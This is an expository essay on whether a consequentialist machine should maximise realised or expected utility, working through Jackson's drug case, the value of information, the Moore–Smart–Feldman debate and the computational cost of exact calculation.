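# Expected utility and realised utility as the goal of a consequentialist machine

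## Two things a consequentialist machine could be told to maximise

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. A consequentialist deciding whether to break a promise compares what will happen if they break it with what will happen if they keep it, and picks whichever leads to the better state of affairs. Deontological theories, the main rivals, treat some acts as wrong whatever their consequences. A third tradition, which goes back to Plato and Aristotle, starts with the character a person ought to have and then turns to acts.

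Utilitarianism is the best-known form of consequentialism. Jeremy Bentham proposed in the late eighteenth century that the moral act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, added up over everybody, with each person counting equally. Others have since replaced pleasure with happiness or well-being, but they still add it up.

That sum is a large part of why utilitarianism interested people in machine ethics, the field that studies how machines ought to behave towards the people around them. A theory that ranks acts by a number looks like something a computer could follow. The computer scientist James Gips, in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, a paper he first presented at a workshop in 1991, listed what a robot would need in order to reason this way:

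1. a way of describing the present situation
2. a way of generating the actions it could take
3. a means of predicting the situation that each action would lead to
4. a method of evaluating how good a situation is.

Suppose a household robot finds its owner lying on the kitchen floor. It detects the man, the wet tiles and the telephone on the wall (part 1). It lists its possible actions: call an ambulance, help him up, ask him what happened, or carry on mopping (part 2). It predicts the outcome of each action (part 3) and scores each prediction (part 4). It then takes the action with the highest score.

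Gips placed the ethics of the machine in part 4. He scored a situation with a weighted sum, multiplying each person's well-being by a weight for that person and adding the results. The weights distinguish one moral outlook from another. An egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0; an altruist gives himself 0 and everyone else a positive weight; a utilitarian gives everyone the same weight. Gips also noted what he called a tremendous problem of measurement, since there is no agreed way to put one person's happiness on the same scale as another's. A machine would face this problem even if it had complete knowledge of the future and could calculate at any speed, so it is separate from the difficulties discussed here, and we will assume that the robot has such a scale.

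Gips acknowledged that it is difficult to write a program that predicts the effects of an action. But part 3 of his list has the robot predict a single resulting situation for each action, with no probabilities, and a real robot can seldom narrow the possibilities to one. The man on the floor may have slipped, in which case helping him up is a good idea, or he may have had a stroke, in which case it is possibly a bad one. The designer can tell the machine either to judge an action by the outcome that will actually occur, or to judge it by all the outcomes that might occur, weighted by how likely each one is.

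### Realised utility and expected utility

Let *a* be an act open to the machine, and let *w* be a world, meaning one complete way things could turn out, in enough detail to settle what would follow from each act. Then U(a, w) is the total well-being that results if the machine does *a* and the world is *w*. Part 4 of Gips's robot produces this number.

The **realised utility** of an act *a* is U(a, w), where *w* is the actual world. Some writers call this actual utility and others absolute utility, though "absolute" here does not imply a scale with a fixed zero or moral absolutes. Acts the machine never performs also have a realised utility, which is the value of what would have followed. A machine told to maximise realised utility therefore has to be right about every act on its list, although it will see the outcome of only one.

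The **expected utility** of an act is an average over worlds:

EU(a) = Σ_w p(w | a) · U(a, w)

Here p(w | a) is the probability of world *w* given that the machine does *a*. The formula multiplies how good each possible world would be by its probability given the act, then adds up the results.

The probabilities represent what the machine should believe given its evidence, so two robots with different evidence can assign different expected utilities to the same act without either making a mistake. For example, a robot that has read the man's medical history may calculate a different expected utility for helping him up than a robot that has not, although the realised utility is the same for both.

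The word "utility" means different things in decision theory and in utilitarianism, and the two are easy to confuse. In decision theory, the theory of choice under uncertainty, a utility is a number that represents how strongly a chooser prefers an outcome. Maximising expected utility is a rule for handling uncertainty that leaves open what the chooser should value, so a perfect egoist can follow it, and so can a machine that cares only about its stock of paper clips. A machine is utilitarian only if its utility function, U, adds up everybody's well-being with equal weights.

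In 1982, about nine years before Gips's list, the statistician I. J. Good suggested that an ultra-intelligent machine, one that far outdoes the cleverest human being at every intellectual task, would adopt the principle "maximise expected utility". The principle includes the element that Gips's list lacks. It does not by itself settle whether such a machine would be good to have around, because it works equally well with any U. It also leaves open how much of the calculation a less intelligent machine could manage.

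### A case where the two come apart

An essay on the website Reducing Suffering distinguishes the two targets with a medical example. Bob must choose between two procedures for a patient. Treatment A causes 10 minutes of pain for certain. Treatment B causes no pain with probability 0.9 and 20 minutes of pain with probability 0.1. The treatments are otherwise identical, and the pain has no lasting effects. So only two possible worlds matter, one in which B would cause this patient no pain and one in which it would cause 20 minutes of pain.

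| Minutes of pain | B would go well (0.9) | B would go badly (0.1) | Expected pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Treatment B | 0 | 20 | 2 |

The expected pain of treatment B is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 20 = 2 minutes, compared with 10 minutes for A. Utility here is the negative of pain, so B has the higher expected utility. The two treatments would have equal expected utility if the chance of B's bad outcome were one half.

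The 2 minutes is an average over patients who have treatment B, each of whom suffers for either 20 minutes or not at all. If this patient suffers for 20 minutes, A would have been better by 10 minutes. Bob will then have chosen the act with the higher expected utility but the lower realised utility, even though he made no mistake in his reasoning.

If Bob gives A to a hundred such patients, they suffer 1,000 minutes in total. If he maximises expected utility by giving them all B, they can expect to suffer about 200. A doctor who somehow knew in advance how B would go for each patient could maximise realised utility. She would give B to the ninety or so whom it would not hurt and A to the ten or so whom it would, for a total of about 100 minutes. Bob's patients can expect to suffer about 100 minutes more than hers because he lacks her knowledge, and he cannot reduce that difference by thinking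 harder about the same evidence.

The Reducing Suffering essay argues that Bob's choice was a good one even in the case that went wrong, and its reason is consequentialist. On this view, the purpose of judging a decision is to influence later ones. If Bob faces the same choice again, B will still be the better bet, and blaming him for the bad outcome would push him towards A and so towards more pain. This seems right to me for a single doctor with good statistics, but the argument depends on the accuracy of the probabilities used to calculate expected utility. If the probability of 0.1 was a poor estimate, the bad outcome may be a reason for Bob to revise it, as the essay also allows.

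### Two early objections

Both targets matter because critics of utilitarian machines raised two similar-sounding difficulties. Cloos (2005) presents them together in *The Utilibot Project*, a proposal for a household robot that would act to maximise human well-being.

One objection to act utilitarianism is that it demands impossible knowledge. The theory, which applies the test of utility to each individual act, seems to require an agent to do what will *actually* have the best consequences, rather than what might have them. To know this before acting, the agent would have to be omniscient, which no person is and no machine will be. Cloos found this objection in *Towards Machine Ethics* (2004), by Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen. However, he also cited the paper for the view that act utilitarianism lends itself to quantification and is therefore a natural choice for a machine.

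The other is about calculation. Cloos attributed it to Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, whose *Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000) was among the first papers on whether a machine could compute the answers that ethical theories call for. In Cloos's paraphrase, nobody can calculate all the consequences of all the possible acts, for everyone they affect, for all time.

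This objection contains two complaints, and the second is stronger. The first is about speed, since Cloos also described the objection as one about real-world decisions in real time. A robot that needs a week to decide whether to call an ambulance is useless even if it decides correctly, but a faster computer might solve that problem. The second comes from the words "for all time". If consequences never stop, the sum has no last term, and even a faster computer could not finish it. A writer in the magazine Yale Scientific raised the same worry as a practical matter for designers, asking where a machine should stop counting something as a result of its act and how far into the future it should look.

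Bob's case does not show any of this because it is limited to one patient, two treatments and two outcomes, and the pain has no lasting effects. Without those limits, Bob could also wait a day, change the dose or send the patient to a colleague. A patient who suffers for 20 minutes may put off seeing a doctor the next time, and may talk her brother out of seeing one as well. Whether her brother is ill then affects his employer and his children. An exact total would depend on these effects even if they were small.

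In Gips's robot, the objection about knowledge applies only to part 3, because the machine cannot identify which prediction is true. The objection about calculation applies to part 2, where the machine must generate every possible act, to part 3, where it must follow each act's effects without end, and to part 4, where it must score the result for everyone.

The demand for omniscience and the demand for endless calculation can each arise without the other. A bet on one toss of a fair coin requires almost no calculation, but no amount of calculation would let the gambler predict how the coin will land. In chess, both players see the whole board and the rules leave nothing to chance, but there are so many possible continuations that no computer has worked through them all from the opening position. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his work on machine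 morality, made the same distinction when he said that there is not enough time to compute all the consequences of an action "even if one had perfect information".

Allen was speaking of moral decisions in general, and he counted the logical consequences of an action as well as the actual ones. He thought explicit moral rules can also draw a machine into what he and his co-author Wendell Wallach called a "computational black hole", where it can never gather and process all the information that the rules make relevant. If he is right, the difficulty affects any ethical theory that gives some weight to consequences. It is worst for utilitarianism, because if the calculation cannot be completed, a utilitarian has no other basis for a decision. Allen concluded that a moral agent needs ready dispositions to react acceptably, and principles to check and correct those dispositions.

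Cloos argued that both objections rest on confusing a standard of what makes acts right with a procedure that an agent must carry out. The robot, he said, can use a different procedure and choose the act with the highest expected utility. This helps with omniscience because Bob can calculate expected utility without knowing which of the two worlds he is in, as long as he has their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1.

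Maximising expected utility answers the objection about knowledge, but it is much harder to see how it answers the one about calculation. Given perfect foresight, a machine that maximises realised utility has to evaluate only one world for each act. A machine that maximises expected utility has to evaluate every world that its evidence leaves possible, with the same list of acts, number of people and length of future to consider.

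## Why a decision cannot aim at realised utility directly

A machine can base its choice only on what it has observed. If two possible worlds look the same to it before it acts, it will treat them the same way, even if the best act in one would be a disaster in the other. Telling it to maximise realised utility therefore means telling it to respond to a difference it cannot detect. Its designer has to give it an instruction it can follow without knowing which world it is in. A well-known medical example shows that it is dangerous to use the most obvious such instruction, which is to do whatever is most likely to turn out best.

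### Jackson's drug case

The philosopher Frank Jackson published the example in 1991, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens its discussion with it. Jill is a physician whose patient, John, has a troublesome but not serious skin complaint. She can prescribe one of three drugs. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which.

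Suppose relief is worth 8, a complete cure 10 and death −100. To simplify the arithmetic, we assume that drug A is certain to bring relief and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Prescription | B cures, C kills (0.5) | C cures, B kills (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Drug B | 10 | −100 | −45 |
| Drug C | −100 | 10 | −45 |

The expected utility of B is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45, and C has the same. Drug A has the highest expected utility, at 8. Yet A is the only drug that Jill knows is not the best, because in either world another drug would do better by 2.

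A machine that chose the act most likely to be best would never prescribe A, which has no chance of being best. It would give B or C and kill about half its patients. The rule fails because it ignores how much is lost when the choice is wrong. It can fail even when B and C are not tied. Suppose new evidence makes it 90 per cent likely that B is the cure. B is then very probably the best drug, but its expected utility is 9 − 10 = −1, well below A's 8. B has the higher expected utility only when its chance of being the cure exceeds 108/110, or about 98.2 per cent.

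J. J. C. Smart (1973) had already drawn the distinction in *Utilitarianism For and Against*. He wanted utilitarians to appraise choices by their likely success, by which he meant maximising the probable benefit rather than probably maximising the benefit. He then blurred the point by adding that it is rational to do what you reasonably think is right. He used "right" for the act that in fact has the best results, and Jill reasonably thinks that prescribing A is not right in that sense, yet she should prescribe it.

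Jill even knows for certain that A does not maximise realised utility. "Do not prescribe A" is therefore true of the best act, but she can follow it only by giving B, giving C or leaving John untreated, and she has no good reason to do any of these. A machine can likewise go badly wrong by acting on certain information that an act is not the best, if it has no information about which act to choose instead.

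A designer who cares only about what actually happens to patients still ends up using expected utility. The evidence is the same in both worlds, so a program for Jill's situation must prescribe the same drug in both, whether A, B or C. (It could also toss a coin between B and C, which has an expected utility of −45.) No program gets 10 in both worlds. The designer can compare programs by averaging the results each would produce in the two worlds, weighted by the worlds' probabilities. The averages for A, B and C are 8, −45 and −45, which are the expected utilities in the table. The values being averaged are all realised utilities, but the designer has to compare programs across worlds because nobody can compare them in the actual one.

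### What the missing knowledge would be worth

Suppose a laboratory could tell Jill which drug is the cure. She would prescribe it, and John would get 10 whichever drug it was. Without the laboratory she does best by prescribing A, for 8. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 8 = 2 to her before she hears it. Decision theorists call this the **value of perfect information**. When the machine's act does not affect which world it is in, the general formula is

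VPI = Σ_w p(w) · max_a U(a, w) − max_a Σ_w p(w) · U(a, w)

The first term is the average result for an agent who learns which world is actual and then picks the best act for it, and so always maximises realised utility. The second is the average result for an agent who must pick one act for all the worlds. The difference is never negative, because the informed agent could pick the same act as the uninformed one. It measures the average loss from having to aim at expected utility instead of realised utility. In Bob's choice between two treatments, the doctor who knew in advance how each patient would react reduced average pain to 1 minute, compared with Bob's 2, so perfect information was worth 1 minute less pain per patient.

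The laboratory's answer is worth so little to Jill because drug A lets her avoid the gamble between B and C, where the wrong choice would be 110 worse than the right one. If drug A did not exist and leaving the complaint alone were worth 0, the answer would be worth 10.

Imperfect information can be worth nothing. Suppose the laboratory is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever drug is the cure. If Jill prescribes the drug it names, her expected utility is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. She does better with A whatever the laboratory tells her, so she has no reason to ask. A laboratory that is right 99 per cent of the time gives her 8.9, which is 0.9 more than A, so its answer is worth 0.9. No test can be worth more than perfect information, which is worth 2 here, so Jill should refuse any test that lowers John's utility by more than 2 through delay or discomfort. Similarly, the household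 robot that finds its owner on the floor should ask him what happened only if some answer would change what it does and the expected benefit of that change outweighs the delay.

### Whether the better bet is the right act

Most people agree that Jill should prescribe A. Philosophers disagree about whether she then acts *rightly*, and the disagreement goes back at least to the chapter "Ethics in Relation to Conduct" in G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore defined a person's duty as the possible act that will produce the greatest total good. He saw that to prove that an act is a duty, one would have to know all its effects throughout an infinite future and how good each one is. One would also have to know the same about every alternative, including those that never occurred to anyone. He concluded that we can never be sure what our duty is.

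Moore kept his definition of duty despite this. He argued that if we later learn another act would have done more good, we admit that we failed to do our duty, and that it would be a contradiction to call it a pity that someone did their duty. It is a pity that Jill did not give John the cure, so on Moore's account she failed in her duty, although nobody could have told her how to avoid failing.

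Broad (1914) contrasted Moore's theory of rightness with Bertrand Russell's, which makes rightness depend on what consequences were probable when the agent acted. Broad thought Moore's theory simpler but at first sight much more paradoxical. On Moore's theory, a careful person whose plan fails through an unforeseeable accident has acted wrongly, while a reckless one who gets lucky has acted rightly. The theory softens this by separating rightness from praise and blame, so the careful person acted wrongly but does not deserve blame.

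Smart drew the same distinction in different words. He called an act "right" if it actually had the best results and "rational" if it was the best choice given the agent's evidence. His example was a man near Berchtesgaden in 1938 who jumps into a river to save a drowning person, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescuer did the wrong thing from a motive we want people to have, and Smart thought we might even give him a medal to encourage others.

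Defenders of the expected view think this gives too much credit to luck. Feldman's *Actual Utility, the Objection from Impracticality, and the Move to Expected Utility* (2006) collects several of their arguments. Bart Gruzalski described a driver who overtakes at a dangerous spot and gets through safely. He said the driver was lucky but denied that overtaking was right. Graham Oddie and Peter Menzies considered a doctor who prescribes a medicine that will probably kill the patient but happens to cure him, and held that the doctor acted wrongly by imposing an unnecessary risk. Jackson argued that a theory meant to guide action has to work with something the agent has in mind, and that Jill cannot act on "whichever drug is in fact the cure".

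The actual view also depends on facts about acts that nobody performs. Hajek, in *Consequentialism Cluelessness Clumsiness and Counterfactuals*, points out that an agent performs only one of the available acts, so only that act has consequences, and they are trivially both the best and the worst. To be useful, the theory has to compare them with what *would* have followed from the other acts, and sometimes there may be no fact about that. If a gambler declines a bet and nobody tosses the coin, it is hard to see what could make it true that the coin would have landed heads. Feldman notes that someone who thinks nature is indeterministic might adopt expected utility for this reason alone, regardless of what people can know.

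In *Act-utilitarianism* (1971), R. Eugene Bales offered a way to keep Moore's standard without requiring anyone to apply it. He argued that critics who raised practical difficulties had failed to separate an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for making decisions. Chess has a similar distinction. A winning move is one after which the player can force a win, and this definition holds even in positions that nobody can work out. Players choose their moves by other means, and even a good method may sometimes lead them to a losing move.

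For a machine, much of this dispute is about labels, because Smart and Jackson could install the same program and disagree only about whether to call its choices right. But the disagreement matters in practice when somebody reviews the machine's record. Suppose a medical robot gave drug B on Jill's evidence and the patient recovered. A reviewer who looks only at realised utility will record a success, two points better than drug A would have done, while one who looks at expected utility will record a serious fault and so might prevent a later death.

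Even expected utility is an unreliable guide to blame, as Feldman showed with two imaginary doctors. One has been drinking, keeps making mistakes in his sums, gives up and hands over the first bottle in his drawer. By luck, it is the treatment with the highest expected utility. The other looks everything up and checks his calculation twice, but a burst of solar radiation disturbs his calculator and he prescribes a treatment with slightly lower expected utility. Judging them by expected utility alone would excuse the drunk doctor and blame the careful one, which would be strange. Anyone investigating a machine's decision would likewise want to know how the machine reached it, since a good choice made by a faulty process is unlikely to be repeated.

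### Many choices and one choice

So far the case for expected utility is that it gives a sensible answer for Jill. A more general argument starts from repetition. Suppose a machine makes *n* choices. Let X_i be the realised utility of the *i*-th act and EU_i its expected utility. If the outcomes are independent and no outcome can differ from its expectation by more than some fixed amount M, then the average difference

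(1/n) · Σ_i (X_i − EU_i)

has a standard deviation of at most M/√n. As *n* grows this shrinks towards zero, so the average realised utility settles close to the average expected utility. This is a form of the law of large numbers.

The pain from Bob's treatment B averages 2 minutes with a standard deviation of 6, and one patient in ten does worse on it than on treatment A. Ten patients given B will suffer more in total than ten given A only if at least six of them react badly, which has a probability of about one in 7,000. With a hundred patients, the average pain from B has a standard deviation of only 0.6 minutes, so the 10 minutes of pain from A is more than thirteen standard deviations above B's mean. A machine that makes many such choices and whose only goal is realised utility therefore has a strong reason to maximise expected utility, because doing so will almost certainly produce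 a better total.

The argument does not extend to a single choice with very high stakes. Suppose a machine controls a dam during a flood that endangers 100,000 people. Opening one gate will certainly save 900 of them, though nobody can tell in advance which 900. Opening another has a 1 per cent chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves no one. The gamble has the higher expected number saved, 1,000 against 900, and over a very large number of floods it would save more people. In this one flood, however, there is a 99 per cent chance that it will save nobody. Even over a hundred independent floods, there is a 37 per cent chance that the gamble never succeeds, whereas the safe gate would have saved 90,000 people.

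Repetition also does not help when the stakes keep growing with no limit set in advance. Suppose a machine repeatedly bets everything it has, with a 0.6 probability of doubling it and a 0.4 probability of losing it all, which ends the series. Each round multiplies its expected holdings by 1.2, so after ten rounds they are about six times what it started with. But the chance that it has anything left is 0.6 to the power of 10, or about 0.6 per cent.

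Independence can also fail less visibly, when many choices share an error. If a manufacturer installs the same wrong probability in ten thousand robots, their mistakes will not cancel out. Their choices will resemble one very large choice, and the average will approach whatever the true frequencies produce. If treatment B actually hurt 60 per cent of patients, Bob's average would approach 12 minutes, however confident he was in his figure of 2.

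Maximising expected utility in a single case needs a different justification. Decision theorists usually derive it from conditions on choice that are supposed to be reasonable even for a choice made only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several, including the sure-thing principle: if you cannot influence whether an event occurs, and you ought to choose some option if it does and also if it does not, then you ought to choose that option. Given enough such conditions, a theorem shows that there is a utility function for which the permissible options are exactly those with the highest expected utility.

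However, the theorem allows this utility function to be any increasing function of total well-being, including one that flattens out as the total rises. If the dam machine's utility were the square root of the number of people saved, the safe gate would score 30 and the gamble about 3.2. The machine would then choose the safe gate while still satisfying every condition of the theorem. The formula in the previous section, where U is total well-being itself, therefore also assumes that the machine should be neutral about risk to the total.

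John Harsanyi argued for something close to that assumption. He derived a form of utilitarianism, for a fixed population, from expected utility theory, impartiality and the principle that an option ought to be chosen if it is better for each person separately, taking uncertainty into account. At the dam, if everyone is equally likely to be among the 900, the safe gate gives each person a 0.9 per cent chance of survival and the gamble gives each person 1 per cent, so each of the 100,000 has a reason to want the gamble. This is a much better argument for opening the risky gate once than any appeal to floods that will never happen. It will not persuade everyone, because some consequentialists think it reasonable to avoid risk to the overall result, and they usually reject the sure-thing principle to allow for this.

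### Whose probabilities count

The 0.5 in Jill's calculation could be her own degree of belief or the figure that the medical literature supports. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these differ if Jill fails to fit her beliefs to her evidence. Suppose a robot has the same evidence as Jill, but its software assigns a probability of 0.99 to B being the cure. It calculates 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9, which is more than 8, so it prescribes B. This maximises expected utility by the robot's own probabilities, but the expected utility of prescribing B on the evidence is −45.

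This robot has perfectly obeyed an instruction to maximise expected utility by its own estimates, so the design needs more than that instruction. The standard must be expected utility given the evidence. The robot can calculate only with the numbers it has, so its designers must check those numbers against something outside it. They can count how often it was right when it reported 0.99. If it was right 95 per cent of the time, their own expected utility for letting it act on such a report in Jill's situation is 4.5, and they should make it correct its figure or stay with drug A. Although the designers know less than the robot about the particular patient, they know more about how the robot goes wrong.

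This check works only for events that happen often enough to count. Smart observed that actuarial tables can give the probability that a friend of a certain age and medical history will die within the year, but nothing comparable gives the probability of a new war. He thought utilitarianism needed *objective* probabilities to be theoretically secure. He considered defining them as the probabilities an unbiased and far-sighted person would assign, but admitted he had no independent test for who that is. He added, fairly, that ordinary prudence has the same problem, but this does not help a designer who has to enter a probability.

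Oddie and Menzies went further and made objective chances, the probabilities that hold in the world whatever anyone believes, the thing a moral agent should ultimately be guided by. Since agents seldom know the chances, their practical rule averages over hypotheses about them. In Feldman's account of the rule, the probability of an outcome O given an act *a* becomes

Σ_i Cr(K_i) · Ch_i(O | a)

where Cr(K_i) is the agent's degree of belief in the hypothesis K_i and Ch_i is the chance that the outcome would have if K_i were true. If Jill thinks it equally likely that B's chance of curing John is 0.99 or 0.9, she should use 0.945. The expected utility of B is then about 4, and she should still prescribe A, although one of her two hypotheses would favour B. The rule tells the agent how to combine her uncertainty about the chances, but it takes the degrees of belief as given, so an overconfident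 robot can apply it and still prescribe B.

A designer must also decide what "the probability of an outcome given an act" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two main answers. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability, which is the probability of the act and the outcome together divided by the probability of the act. Causal decision theory uses a measure of how far the act would bring about the outcome. In hospital records, people for whom someone called an ambulance die more often than people for whom nobody did, because they were sicker to begin with. A household robot that took the raw ratio from these records as its p(w | a) might conclude that calling an ambulance is dangerous. An evidential theorist can reply that the robot should also condition on everything it knows about the patient's symptoms.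 That may well be enough in this example, but it requires records detailed enough for the robot to do so.

### Cloos's reply and Feldman's objection

Cloos relied on Bales's distinction when he replied to the two early objections to utilitarian machines. He pointed out that most utilitarians do not require a decision-maker to establish that an act will actually meet the standard of rightness before choosing it. This is enough to answer the objection that such a machine would have to be omniscient.

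Feldman argued that this kind of reply fails once the complaint is that utilitarianism is impractical. He had found a version of it in a textbook by Mark Timmons, who proposed that people use the principle of maximising expected utility as a decision procedure. Feldman pointed out that the principle is not a procedure at all. It states which acts are right, and because it picks out different acts from the principle of maximising actual utility, the two statements cannot both be correct. A procedure has to consist of steps that someone can take. Feldman wrote out what the steps would have to be:

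1. List your alternatives.
2. List all the possible outcomes of the first alternative.
3. Write down the value of each outcome.
4. Write down the probability of each outcome, given that alternative and your evidence.
5. Multiply each value by its probability.
6. Add up the products.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for every other alternative.
8. Identify the alternatives with the highest totals.
9. Perform one of them.

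He then imagined a real doctor in Jill's position trying to follow them. She cannot finish step 1, because she could prescribe any of the prescription drugs available in the United States, in various doses and combinations. Feldman found a website listing at least 24,000 of these drugs, which make about 288 million possible pairs. At step 2 she must list every way the whole world might go, for all she knows, after each prescription. At step 3 she must value outcomes such as one in which the patient feels better, conceives a child with his wife, and the child grows up to be as bad as Hitler. At step 4 she needs a probability for each outcome. Her evidence may not determine one, and if the step asks only for her opinion, she usually won't have one.

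Feldman thought that finding the act with the highest *actual* utility was daunting enough, and he called this task "double-daunting".

Some of these difficulties apply only to humans. A computer can multiply thousands of values by thousands of probabilities far faster than Jill can, and a program can store a number where she has no opinion. But the stored number may be a bad one, as the overconfident robot showed, and a faster processor does not reduce the number of possible worlds. Feldman does not settle how much computation an exact calculation would take, which is a question for complexity theory. He does establish that Cloos's change of target cannot by itself answer the objection about calculation.

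The usual response is to accept less precision. Smart acknowledged that we often lack exact methods and said we must make do with imprecise ones, even if we sometimes have to toss a penny. Feldman objected that if guessing is good enough for expected utility, a defender of actual utility can permit it too, so moving to expected utility gains nothing.

On this last point Feldman seems to be wrong, as Jackson's case shows. Someone who guesses which act has the highest actual utility will choose B or C, and choosing that way kills about half the patients. Someone who roughly estimates expected utility will choose A. Feldman himself says in a note that doing what seems most likely to be best is a mistake in this case. The estimate can be very rough, because with the values in the table, A has the highest expected utility whenever B's chance of being the cure is between about 1.8 and 98.2 per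 cent. Jill therefore doesn't need a number at step 4, as long as she knows that she is far from certain either way.

In her comments on Feldman's paper, Elizabeth Harman suggested that we might know which option has the greatest expected utility without calculating it. Feldman replied that only a mathematical savant could look at long lists of values and probabilities and see the answer. He is right when there are a thousand outcomes with similar totals, but not in the case of Jill's three drugs, where one comparison matters far more than the others.

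Feldman allowed that calculating expected utilities can make sense in unusual circumstances, when there are few alternatives, somebody can look up the success rates and side effects, and there is time to do the sums. Cloos planned to test his first robot in roughly those conditions. It would work in a laboratory full of sensors, monitor one person, and do three household tasks, which were mopping the floor, making tea and wiping the kitchen counter. He restricted it because there were too many possible emergencies and injuries for a first robot to cover. The robot's calculation would be short because of these restrictions, which came from Cloos and not from the formula for expected utility. Jill's wide margin for error likewise depends on someone having already reduced 24,000 drugs to three, and the whole future of the world to the state of John's skin and whether he survives.

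## What an exact expected-utility calculation costs

Cloos offered expected utility as a target that a real robot could meet. To see how much calculation this would take, suppose the household robot plans ten steps ahead and can choose among three acts at each step. If it knows exactly how its world works and nothing happens by chance, each plan leads to one history, a complete sequence of acts and results. The robot works out the history for each of the 3^10 = 59,049 plans and picks the plan whose history contains the most well-being. A plan's expected utility equals its realised utility here, because each plan has only one possible outcome.

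Suppose that each act can turn out in two ways. Each plan can then lead to any of 2^10 = 1,024 histories, and the plans together have 6^10 = 60,466,176. The robot no longer needs to know which history will occur, but if it goes through them one by one, it has 1,024 times as many to consider. A modern computer can easily handle sixty million histories, but longer plans become a problem, as the table shows for a computer that checks a billion histories per second.

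| Steps | Histories without chance | Time | Histories with two outcomes per act | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.00006 seconds | 60,466,176 | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 3.5 seconds | 3.7 × 10^15 | 42 days |
| 30 | 2.1 × 10^14 | 2.4 days | 2.2 × 10^23 | 7 million years |

The columns without chance describe a machine that has perfect foresight without computing it. A robot without foresight can do better than fixing all ten acts in advance if it chooses each act after seeing the earlier results. For example, it can ask the man on the floor what happened and then decide whether to call an ambulance. A plan that specifies an act for every possible result has 1,023 decision points over ten steps, so there are 3^1023 such plans, a number with 489 digits. The robot can find the best plan without comparing them one at a time. It starts from the last decisions, averages the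 two outcomes of each act, keeps the best act, and carries its value back to the step before. This covers each of the sixty million histories once.

A machine can sometimes calculate expected utility without listing every possible history. Suppose a robot delivers medicine to ten patients and each delivery has a 0.9 chance of success. There are 1,024 possible patterns of success and failure, but the expected number of successful deliveries is 10 × 0.9 = 9, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even if the deliveries are not independent. A utilitarian total is a sum over people, so a utilitarian machine can often use this rule. Expected utility is then easier to calculate than realised utility, which depends on the actual result of every delivery. The rule helps less when effects interact. If a patient benefits only when both the medicine and a nurse arrive, the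 robot needs the probability that both will arrive, which may take a lot of computation to find.

### Slow problems and impossible ones

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input. A method runs in **polynomial time** if the number of steps never exceeds a constant times a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. If a method takes 2^n steps, each extra item in the input doubles the number of steps. A computer a million times faster can handle a thousand times as many items in the same time if the number of steps grows as n², but only about twenty more items if it grows as 2^n.

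Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, introduces exponential growth with a salad bar. Sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each taste good and be horrible together, so a customer who wants the best possible salad has to consider every combination. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 salads, which would take 34 years to imagine at one per second. At a billion per second, fifty ingredients would take 13 days and sixty about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for sixty, which is the time at one salad per second.)

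Nobody has found a shortcut for some other problems, though they look as if they should have one. Suppose a hospital has thirty nurses, each either on or off duty tonight, and a list of conditions such as "Ann or Bill must be on duty, or Carol must be off". Anyone can quickly check a proposed rota against the list. Finding a rota that meets every condition, or showing that none exists, may be much harder, because there are about a billion possible rotas. Computer scientists call this kind of problem satisfiability.

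Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is **NP-hard** if a polynomial-time method for solving it would provide one for every problem in NP. NP-hard problems are intractable in the sense that no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

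An **undecidable** problem is worse, because no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, even with unlimited time and memory. The term applies to a whole family of cases, though, and some of those cases may be easy.

### When the machine already knows the consequences

Stenseke begins with a machine that has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports the value of an act's consequences in a single operation. The aim is to separate the difficulty of predicting consequences from the difficulty of choosing between them. The machine is effectively omniscient, so a machine that maximised realised utility would also have to do any computation that remains.

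Choosing one act from n takes little computation. The machine queries the oracle about each act and stores the best so far. Stenseke counts 3 + 5n operations for this, so ten acts take 53. If utility is the sum of several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the machine makes one query for each pair of act and value.

An exact calculation takes more computation when acts can be combined. The household robot could call an ambulance, unlock the front door and fetch a blanket. The value of doing all three may differ from the sum of their separate values, since an ambulance crew is of little use if it cannot get in. With n acts there are 2^n − 1 possible combinations, so four acts give 15. If the order matters too, four acts give 64 plans: 4 with one act, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four. Ten acts give 1,023 combinations but 9,864,100 ordered plans. Twenty acts give about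 6.6 × 10^18 ordered plans, and a computer that asked the oracle a billion questions a second would need about 210 years to evaluate them all.

If the machine has no information about how the acts interact, it must evaluate every plan, because any plan it skipped might be the best. A fast method for every NP-hard problem would not change this. If the values of the acts add up, the machine can check each of the n acts once and include those with a positive value. Most real decisions fall between these two cases. Unlocking the door affects whether the ambulance crew can get in but has nothing to do with the blanket, so a program with this information can consider the blanket separately.

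The amount of computation can also grow with the number of people affected. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) distinguish the breadth of a moral problem, which is the range of beings that count, from its depth, which is the amount of inference needed to evaluate how they interact. They argue that limited resources force a trade-off between the two. A machine that can score each person's well-being separately needs only one more score for each additional person. But if well-being depends on how each pair of people get on, the machine has to consider 6 pairs in a household of four and 499,500 in a town of 1,000. Utilitarian principles count everyone equally, so a utilitarian machine cannot leave people out and has to save computation by simplifying their interactions.

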